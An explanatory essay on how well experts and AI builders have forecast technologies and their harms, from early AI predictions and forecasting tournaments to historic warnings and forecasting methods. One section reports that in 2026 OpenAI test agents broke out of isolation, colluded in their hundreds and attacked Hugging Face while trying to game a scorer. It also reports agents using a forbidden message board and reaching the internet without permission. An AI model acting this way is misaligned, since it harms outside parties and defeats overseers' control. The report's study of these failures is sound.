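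Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen, but quantitative methods such as extending a trend were better at predicting when. This is a reason to trust experts more on whether a machine is possible than on when it will arrive, although they may have picked safer events to forecast. Events arrived early about as often as late, so these results give no reason to assume that experts are usually too cautious or too optimistic.

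Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up study, which Mullins published in 2018, that aimed to cover at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more. Some of its scores were strange. In 1975 a forecaster described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but the stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. The study also marked as wrong a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, because the figure had reached 55% in 1985. The forecast was only about three points below the actual 1990 figure of 58.5%. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

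Kott and Perconti's 76% accuracy figure is probably too high. They took 81 forecasts from five sources, one of them a novel, and turned cautious statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain predictions. Ten senior US Army scientists scored these predictions about two years before 2020. A technology counted if any developed country had tested a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. Some predictions were also easy. One, from 1999, was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, and the US Air Force fitted such a laser to a Predator that same year.

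Their comparison between fields is more useful, because the same judges used the same rules throughout. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Albright and Fye also found that forecasts about computers did best. So Tetlock's results about politics may be too pessimistic a guide to AI, which is a computing technology.

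All these studies start from a list of predictions, so they leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation. A forecaster who made ten safe predictions and missed the most important invention of the century would get a perfect score. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti repeated their figure for NATO as "76% or better", but that figure excludes weapons that nobody predicted, which probably worry military planners more.

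### Why nobody knows how good long-range forecasts are

Muehlhauser looked for a study of many varied forecasts, each at least ten years ahead, that avoided the main problems of scoring and interpretation, but found none. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "high-IQ machines" by 2000. A program that could only solve IQ tests might count, and so might a chess computer. Even when forecasts are precise, the records needed to score them may be missing or contradictory.

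Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Verbal estimates are too vague to replace them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

Researchers also need something to compare a forecast with. In 2011, researchers checked 18 yes-or-no predictions made in 1981 about mental health care and found that 13 were right. Someone tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Because few studies compared forecasting methods by experiment, it is hard to say why some forecasts did better than others.

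Muehlhauser found that the record is too poor to show how accurate long-range forecasts are. It is a mistake to cite him as showing that experts can't forecast ten years ahead, and an AI company would be just as mistaken to claim that its own long-range forecasts rely on a proven method.

### Predictions of human-level AI before 2022

The early builders of AI were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

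In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from about 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The pattern was much the same for experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed. People may have chosen dates near enough to be exciting but too far away for a wrong prediction to embarrass them soon.

When AI Impacts later re-examined the same collection, it found that people working specifically on human-level AI gave earlier dates for its arrival than other AI researchers did. The work may make people optimistic, but optimists are also more likely to choose it. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so we can't tell from the collection who was right. Someone who predicted in 2010 that human-level AI was 20 years away may turn out to be nearly correct, even though people had been making the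 same prediction since the 1950s.

Surveys also reach experts who would not otherwise publish a prediction. AI Impacts has asked researchers who published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, conducted after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before.

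The forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was framed. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast was 2116, which is 69 years later. The two questions differ slightly, but it is hard to see why a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would need that much longer to be able to do every job. Researchers with a firm view of the future should not give such different dates, so neither date deserves much trust.

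Some of the nearer-term predictions can now be checked. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models were doing so by early 2023, so the forecast was moderately too slow.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the fairest comparison so far of experts and generalists, because both groups answered the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. In Tetlock's tournaments, superforecasters did much better than chance about a year before a question closed, while ordinary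 forecasters did not.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

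| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no event gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. However, all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

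The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but their knowledge of AI may not be the reason. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology or follow it closely may expect it to advance quickly whatever it is, in which case their accuracy depends on whether it does.

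Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules suit many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the tournament can't show whose estimates of long-term risk deserve more trust.

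### Builders' recent forecasts

Few builders of frontier AI have taken part in forecasting tournaments, and well-known people have little reason to. Tetlock and Gardner point out that everyone expects a famous pundit to beat ordinary people, so the best a pundit can do in a tournament is meet that expectation. The builders' known forecasts therefore come mostly from interviews, essays and bets.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant, but the change came more slowly than he predicted even at his own company, which is the most favourable measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026, two months after the year was up. The share had been in the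 low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast that it would stay below 10% would have been much further off than Amodei's. He also benefits when people believe such forecasts, because his company sells AI for programming.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, is a more careful attempt. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, he and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development they expected in two years would take about three. They deserve credit for checking, but they graded their own work, and a scenario describes one course of events without giving a probability for each event.

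Builders can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led research on AI safety at OpenAI, published a forecast giving AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, almost exactly what the tournament's experts estimated a few months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who does not build frontier models, put the chance above 16%. He also wrongly thought it less likely than not, but his forecast was closer.

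### Whether closeness to the work harms judgement

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, a builder | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Too fast |
| Amodei, a builder | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, one a former OpenAI employee | Pace of progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
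| Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached it | Too slow |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2016 | Good school essays by about 2026 | Early 2023 | Too slow |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 24.6% on average for four AI results | All four happened | Too slow |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 9.7% on average for the same results | All four happened | Too slow, by more |

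In recent years, leaders and former employees of frontier AI companies have mostly overestimated the speed of AI progress, while AI researchers in general and skilled generalist forecasters have underestimated it. This pattern is weak because it rests on a few people from the companies whose forecasts became famous, and journalists quote bold predictions more often than dull ones. The groups also mostly answered different questions at different times.

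Even so, the pattern doesn't fit well with the claim that near-term focus makes researchers worse at foresight. If builders were too absorbed in their current problems to see what was coming, the speed of progress in their own field should keep surprising them. Some builders say it does, as Stephanie Chan of Google did in 2026, but the best-known forecasts from frontier companies have erred by expecting progress too soon. Enthusiasm and commercial interest explain that error better than narrow attention does.

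In the only direct comparison, experts did better than generalists on AI and about equally well overall. The data do not show that working closely on AI harms forecasts of what it will be able to do, or that it helps much. A government that wants to know when AI will gain a new ability should ask both groups, look at the trend, and be suspicious of anyone who is very sure.

Forecasts of fully human-level AI are even harder to judge, since its builders can't yet examine the machine they are predicting. Fisher and Severini note that Hinton attributes the difference between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament, and that he explained his own fears by saying he is "mildly depressed". If he is right, forecasts of the distant future may reflect the forecaster's temperament as much as the facts about AI.

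The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, although the superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI in 2022. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

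More of the 2022 questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081. Either way, this one answer will do little to separate the groups, because both thought the event unlikely.

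## Have experts foreseen the wider consequences of their inventions?

Someone who correctly predicts what a machine will do may still be wrong about how it will change society. In 1980 Tim Berners-Lee imagined linking the information on every computer, and the World Wide Web, which he later invented, does much of that. But in his 1999 book about the web, he looked forward to more harmony and understanding. As Technology and Society points out, he did not mention there that governments could use the web for repression and social control.

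Whether a machine gets built depends mostly on whether people can build it and want to. Its wider effects also depend on how many people use it, how they change their behaviour, and what other technologies they combine it with. For example, a wider road may relieve traffic until it attracts more drivers. Many of the web's effects came from smartphones and from social networks funded by advertising, neither of which was common in 1999.

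Suppose a new machine will ruin a town's shops only if five things happen: it works, it becomes cheap, people use it for shopping, the shops fail to adapt and the council does nothing. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. So even a well-informed forecaster will often be wrong about a detailed chain of events. A vague warning is more likely to be right. If the machine could do serious harm in five independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But a warning that something will probably go wrong is little help in deciding what to do about it.

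### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this rarely happens. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive, partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains.

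Collingridge's argument is much like Hughes's technological momentum, but Collingridge adds that people don't yet know what needs changing in the years when change is easy. If he is right, people who build a new technology can't fairly be blamed for much of the harm it does later.

However, the dilemma has exceptions. Someone may see a harm early, and people can sometimes abandon an established technology once they have a substitute. For each harmful technology, knowing who gave a warning, when they gave it, how specific it was and how others responded helps to separate a failure to foresee from a failure to act. Griffin (2024) reports in *Addressing the Unforeseen Deleterious Impacts of Technology* that a task force of American computer scientists made a related distinction between harms that people should have foreseen and harms that were unforeseen.

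### Four warnings

| Harm | Who warned | When | How specific the warning was | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead poisoning from petrol | Health experts outside the industry | By 1925, two years after sales began | It named the harm and how it would spread, but not a dangerous dose | Governments allowed sales for another half-century or more |
| Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants and spray cans | Two university chemists | 1974, more than 40 years after sales began | It named the chemicals and the reaction, but not where the damage would be worst | Some countries banned most such spray cans within five years, and a treaty followed in 1987 |
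| A nuclear arms race | Scientists on the bomb project | June 1945, before the first test | It estimated how many years rivals would need | The United States bombed Japan without a demonstration |
| Global warming from fossil fuels | An oil company's own scientists | From 1977 | It gave a rate of warming | The company cast doubt on the science in public |

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley needed time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the concentrated compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The government called a conference on leaded petrol for May 1925.

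That spring Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. His warning is close to Collingridge's dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge wrote about it. But Henderson saw the need for change while change was still easy, which, according to the dilemma, people usually cannot do.

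The companies suspended sales of leaded petrol while a committee of experts examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. After about seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. The United States began phasing out the fuel only in the 1970s.

The committee's method could not have detected slow damage to children's brains, so part of the problem was ignorance. But the experts knew their study was short, and Henderson had told everyone the harm would be slow, so this was mainly a failure to act. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such histories, suggests a reason. The costs of preventing a harm are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who will pay them, whereas the harm from doing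 nothing is vaguer and comes later.

In 1928 Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. In 1930 Midgley breathed in the new gas in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither. He was right, but CFCs caused harm high in the atmosphere as leaks from millions of refrigerators and spray cans added up.

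In 1930 nobody could have measured the tiny traces of CFCs in the air. James Lovelock later invented an instrument that could, and in 1973 he reported finding them over the Atlantic and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight would break CFCs apart at high altitude and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action to that year, though it accepts that some people may think important clues were missed earlier.

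Until then, nobody had a clear warning to act on. Near-term focus can't explain much of this failure to foresee the damage, because a month of careful thought in 1930 would not have supplied the missing chemistry. Even Molina and Rowland did not predict the ozone hole over Antarctica, where ice clouds speed up the damage. British scientists reported the hole in 1985, and two years later countries agreed to cut CFCs, even though the chemicals were by then part of daily life. Manufacturers could make substitutes, which made this entrenched technology much easier to give up.

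The scientists who built the atomic bomb foresaw some of its political effects before anyone had tested it. On 11 June 1945, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. The report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust between countries and start an arms race, and it advised the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, much sooner than the decade some officials had expected.

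Days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, disagreed with the advice to hold a harmless demonstration of the bomb, reporting that they could think of none likely to end the war. The government had heard the warning when it decided to go ahead, so the danger had been foreseen. The forecast was accurate, but the advice may still have been wrong, because the Soviet Union already had spies inside the project and would probably have built a bomb even after a demonstration.

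The Chicago scientists may have foreseen more partly because they had time. By 1945 their laboratory had finished most of its share of the work, while colleagues at Los Alamos in New Mexico were rushing to get the bomb ready. Their superiors had also set up the committee to consider political and social questions. This supports Hinton's view that absorbing work keeps scientists from thinking about the future, and suggests that they can think about it when their work allows.

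### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists made many forecasts that are easy to check, while the Franck Report contained one. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the oil company, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. They found 16 global temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models the company's scientists had built or run themselves.

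Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Some were variants of a single graph, and if each set counts only once, ten of 12 (83%) matched. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as in academic and government models. The earliest projection, from 1977, was too high.

A forecast with a wide margin of error passes such a test easily. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares the forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that is less accurate than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the measure. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between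 38% and 66% for temperature over time.

In 2000, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not yet understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. Two of the study's three authors have given expert advice in lawsuits over the industry's conduct, so readers may want to check how they interpret the company's motives. But the study used public documents, and anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

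This is the clearest failure to act among the four cases, because the company had good numerical forecasts and argued in public that nobody could make them. Warming was also the easiest of these consequences to forecast, because temperature follows physical laws, which do not change when people publish a prediction. Forecasting how warming will affect harvests, migration or elections is much harder, and the skill scores do not cover such forecasts.

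Outsiders gave the warnings about leaded petrol and CFCs, while insiders gave those about the bomb and the climate, so the four cases don't show that builders are worse at foresight than outsiders. But the insiders who foresaw the most were working on the consequences at the time, as Exxon's climate modellers were. Midgley, by contrast, succeeded at what he was working on, which was improving engines and refrigerators.

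### The warnings nobody remembers

People still talk about Henderson and Franck because events proved them right. Suppose experts give 100 warnings and 20 come true. If people remember 80% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones, they will remember 16 true warnings and 4 false ones. Someone who studies only the remembered warnings will conclude that experts are right 80% of the time, when the real figure is 20%.

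The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people had ignored a warning about a real danger. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they thought suitable. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it in the second volume.

For that volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from a few books. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four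 cases met the definition: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with wrongly ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their study shows that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when it isn't, but it is much weaker evidence about how often warnings come true.

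The definition leaves out every alarm that governments declined to act on. In 1998, for example, a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, but Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of overregulation, but it was still a false warning, which matters when judging whether experts can foresee harm. There may be many more like it. The definition also requires strong evidence of safety, which is hard to produce, so some of the unsettled cases may be false alarms too.

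Two of the four genuine cases were not about inventions. In one of them, President Gerald Ford decided in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population after swine flu broke out among soldiers at an American army base. The programme had $135 million for vaccines and reached 40 million of about 200 million people, but the epidemic never came and the vaccinations caused some deaths. The experts had good reason to worry because the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this, though some members reportedly rejected it in private because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

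False alarms also do harm because, as Technology and Society notes, experts have issued so many warnings since 1945 that people risk becoming numb to them. A government can't act on every warning, and the four famous cases don't show how to tell in advance which ones to believe. But it can at least check specific warnings. Henderson's could have led to a long study of people who lived near busy roads, and Molina and Rowland's led scientists to measure chlorine compounds high in the atmosphere.

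### What researchers had foreseen about AI agents

AI researchers train many systems by reward, which means scoring the system and adjusting it to score higher. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warned of "reward hacking", in which a system may find a way to score well without doing what its designers want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning.

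"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that reward hacking was likely to become more common as AI agents and their environments grew more complex, and that an agent might tamper with whatever calculates its score. All six authors, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at Google, OpenAI or leading universities at the time. People close to the work were therefore looking well beyond the systems of their day, which they described as relatively simple.

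Later research supported experts' early warnings about reward hacking. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers have since defined reward hacking formally and produced related behaviour in controlled experiments. In 2025, one group tested whether agents would cheat by giving them programming tasks that could be passed only by breaking a rule.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents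 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Both accounts describe agents trying to get a score they had not earned, the behavior the 2016 paper had warned about. The agents did not benefit. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

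The investigators are probably right about the motive. They had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Researchers also had a recent clue that impossible tasks might provoke such behaviour, because the 2025 experiment had used them to tempt agents to cheat. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some were unintentionally impossible.

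The form of the attack was harder to foresee. The 2016 paper's main example is a single robot in an office, whereas in this case hundreds of agents divided up the work of attacking another company. Some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. By 2024 other researchers had warned that AI agents might secretly work together, but their warning was too general to predict when this would happen or how many agents would join in. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* says the field still lacks a theory of when and why models misbehave in these ways.

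OpenAI also had warnings about its own systems. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a forbidden message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the people leading its response to a security incident in early July did not understand how important the agents' communication was. They fixed some weaknesses and the tests resumed. The company has since admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

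Researchers had foreseen the general problem a decade earlier, though nobody had forecast its exact form. OpenAI failed to act on signs that appeared weeks before the attack. Collingridge's dilemma does not excuse that failure, because the company could have stopped its own test at any time, and did stop it once it understood what was happening.

The attack is a limited test of whether builders can foresee systemic consequences. It arose partly from how the agents interacted, so testing each agent alone might not have revealed it. But it happened inside one company's experiment, and foreseeing it mostly required knowledge of AI, not of employment or politics.

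The 2016 warning is also easy to remember because it came true. The same paper named four other problems, including robots that do damage while exploring and systems that fail in unfamiliar surroundings. A fair judgement of experts' foresight would have to include those, as well as warnings that look less impressive now. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce convincing lies in bulk. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People did misuse later and better models in this way, so the warning could be seen as either a false alarm or a few years early.

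## Methods that improve forecasts and make researchers look ahead

Midgley could not have predicted in 1930 what CFCs would do to the ozone layer, whatever method he used, because nobody yet knew the chemistry. But people also forecast badly because they are overconfident or forget how often similar things have happened, and researchers miss harms because nobody asks about them. Training, teamwork or a well-timed question might correct those faults.

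Methods that improve forecasts or make researchers look ahead can change what people believe, what researchers plan to do, or what later happens to the public. The effect on the public matters most, but none of the studies below measured it. Measured changes in beliefs or plans are better evidence than participants' own reports of change, because people who have spent hours on an ethics review may say it helped even if it didn't.

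| Method | Effect on beliefs | Effect on research plans |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's training in probability | Measured: more accurate forecasts | Not studied |
| Forecasting in teams | Measured: more accurate forecasts | Not studied |
| Impact statements in research papers | Unknown, though researchers wrote more about harms | Unknown |
| Ethics review before funding | Self-reported: researchers thought about new issues | Self-reported: over half said it influenced their project |
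| A tool that shows past harms | Measured: researchers listed more possible harms | Unknown |

### Training, teams and track records

The best evidence comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. One group, the Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran experiments while it competed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

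The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put 60 forecasters from the top 2% into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

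The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
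| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training lowered it by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone.

The effect of training is small, but training takes only an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that it improved scores by 6–12% across all four years of the tournament. The analysis included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the result may not apply to people who lose interest. Trained forecasters were most accurate when they said they had compared the event with similar past ones. But they chose when to do this, and they may have done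 it on easier questions. In the same data, people who reviewed their past mistakes made worse forecasts, probably because bad forecasts prompted the reviews.

The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because the project selected them for their accuracy. Luck alone doesn't explain their success, since lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters avoided this two years in a row. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. The project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters working alone, so nobody can tell how much working in elite teams improved their forecasts beyond what their own talent and effort achieved.

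The main limitation is that these methods were tested on short-term questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that questions in the wider programme typically had answers within 12 months. Nobody has shown that these methods improve forecasts for 20 years ahead.

Teamwork may not help as much over longer periods. In the first year, untrained teams beat untrained individuals by 5% in the first week of a question and by 29% in the last. In the second year, the gap grew from 17% to 38%. Teams may have done well partly by finding and sharing news as the date of the answer approached, and there is little such news about 2045. Training helped people working alone about as much in the first week as in the last, so its benefit might carry over better to long-range forecasts.

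Good methods can also fail badly on surprises. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that general forecasting skill does not make up for a poor understanding of an unusual trend.

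A frontier developer could still use these methods on questions that will be answered soon. For example, it could ask staff whether an agent will escape from its restricted environment during the next six months of testing. After a few dozen such questions, the company would know whose judgement to trust about its own systems, though not about long-run questions such as unemployment in 2040.

### Combining forecasts

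Combining several people's forecasts usually works better than relying on one. The simplest way is to average them, but the average can be too cautious. Suppose three people each think there is a 70% chance that two countries will sign a treaty. One has read the draft, another has talked to the diplomats, and the third knows the history of such negotiations. The average is 70%, but someone who knew all of this would be more confident, because each person has separate evidence that the countries will sign.

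Using odds makes it easier to allow for this. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 70% chance has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Squaring that gives 5.44, which converts back to a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84%. If the three people had started from 50% and their evidence were completely separate, it would be right to multiply all three odds together, which gives 93%. Squaring is a compromise for people who share some of their information.

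Mellers and colleagues write that their best algorithm made combined forecasts more extreme in a similar way. It also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted older forecasts.

Squaring makes the forecast too extreme when forecasters share most of their information. If all three read the same newspaper article and know nothing else, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the right answer is still 70%. The same is true if they have already discussed the question and taken one another's evidence into account. Squaring also makes overconfidence worse. In the tournament, when people said early on that they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 70% of the time.

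For rare disasters, squaring the odds can push the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose three experts each give a 10% chance of a catastrophe, or odds of 1/9. Squaring gives odds of 1/81, or about a 1.2% chance. But if catastrophes of this kind normally have a 1% chance, or odds of 1/99, and each expert has found separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, then the combined evidence multiplies them by 11³. That gives odds of about 13.4, or a 93% chance. The same three forecasts could therefore justify a very low probability or a very high one, depending on where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

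Researchers can choose how far to adjust forecasts by testing different adjustments on questions that already have answers. Hardly any such questions exist for the long-run risks of AI. Anyone who combines experts' estimates of those risks should therefore publish each expert's estimate and reasons, so readers can see how much the evidence overlaps.

### AI systems as forecasters

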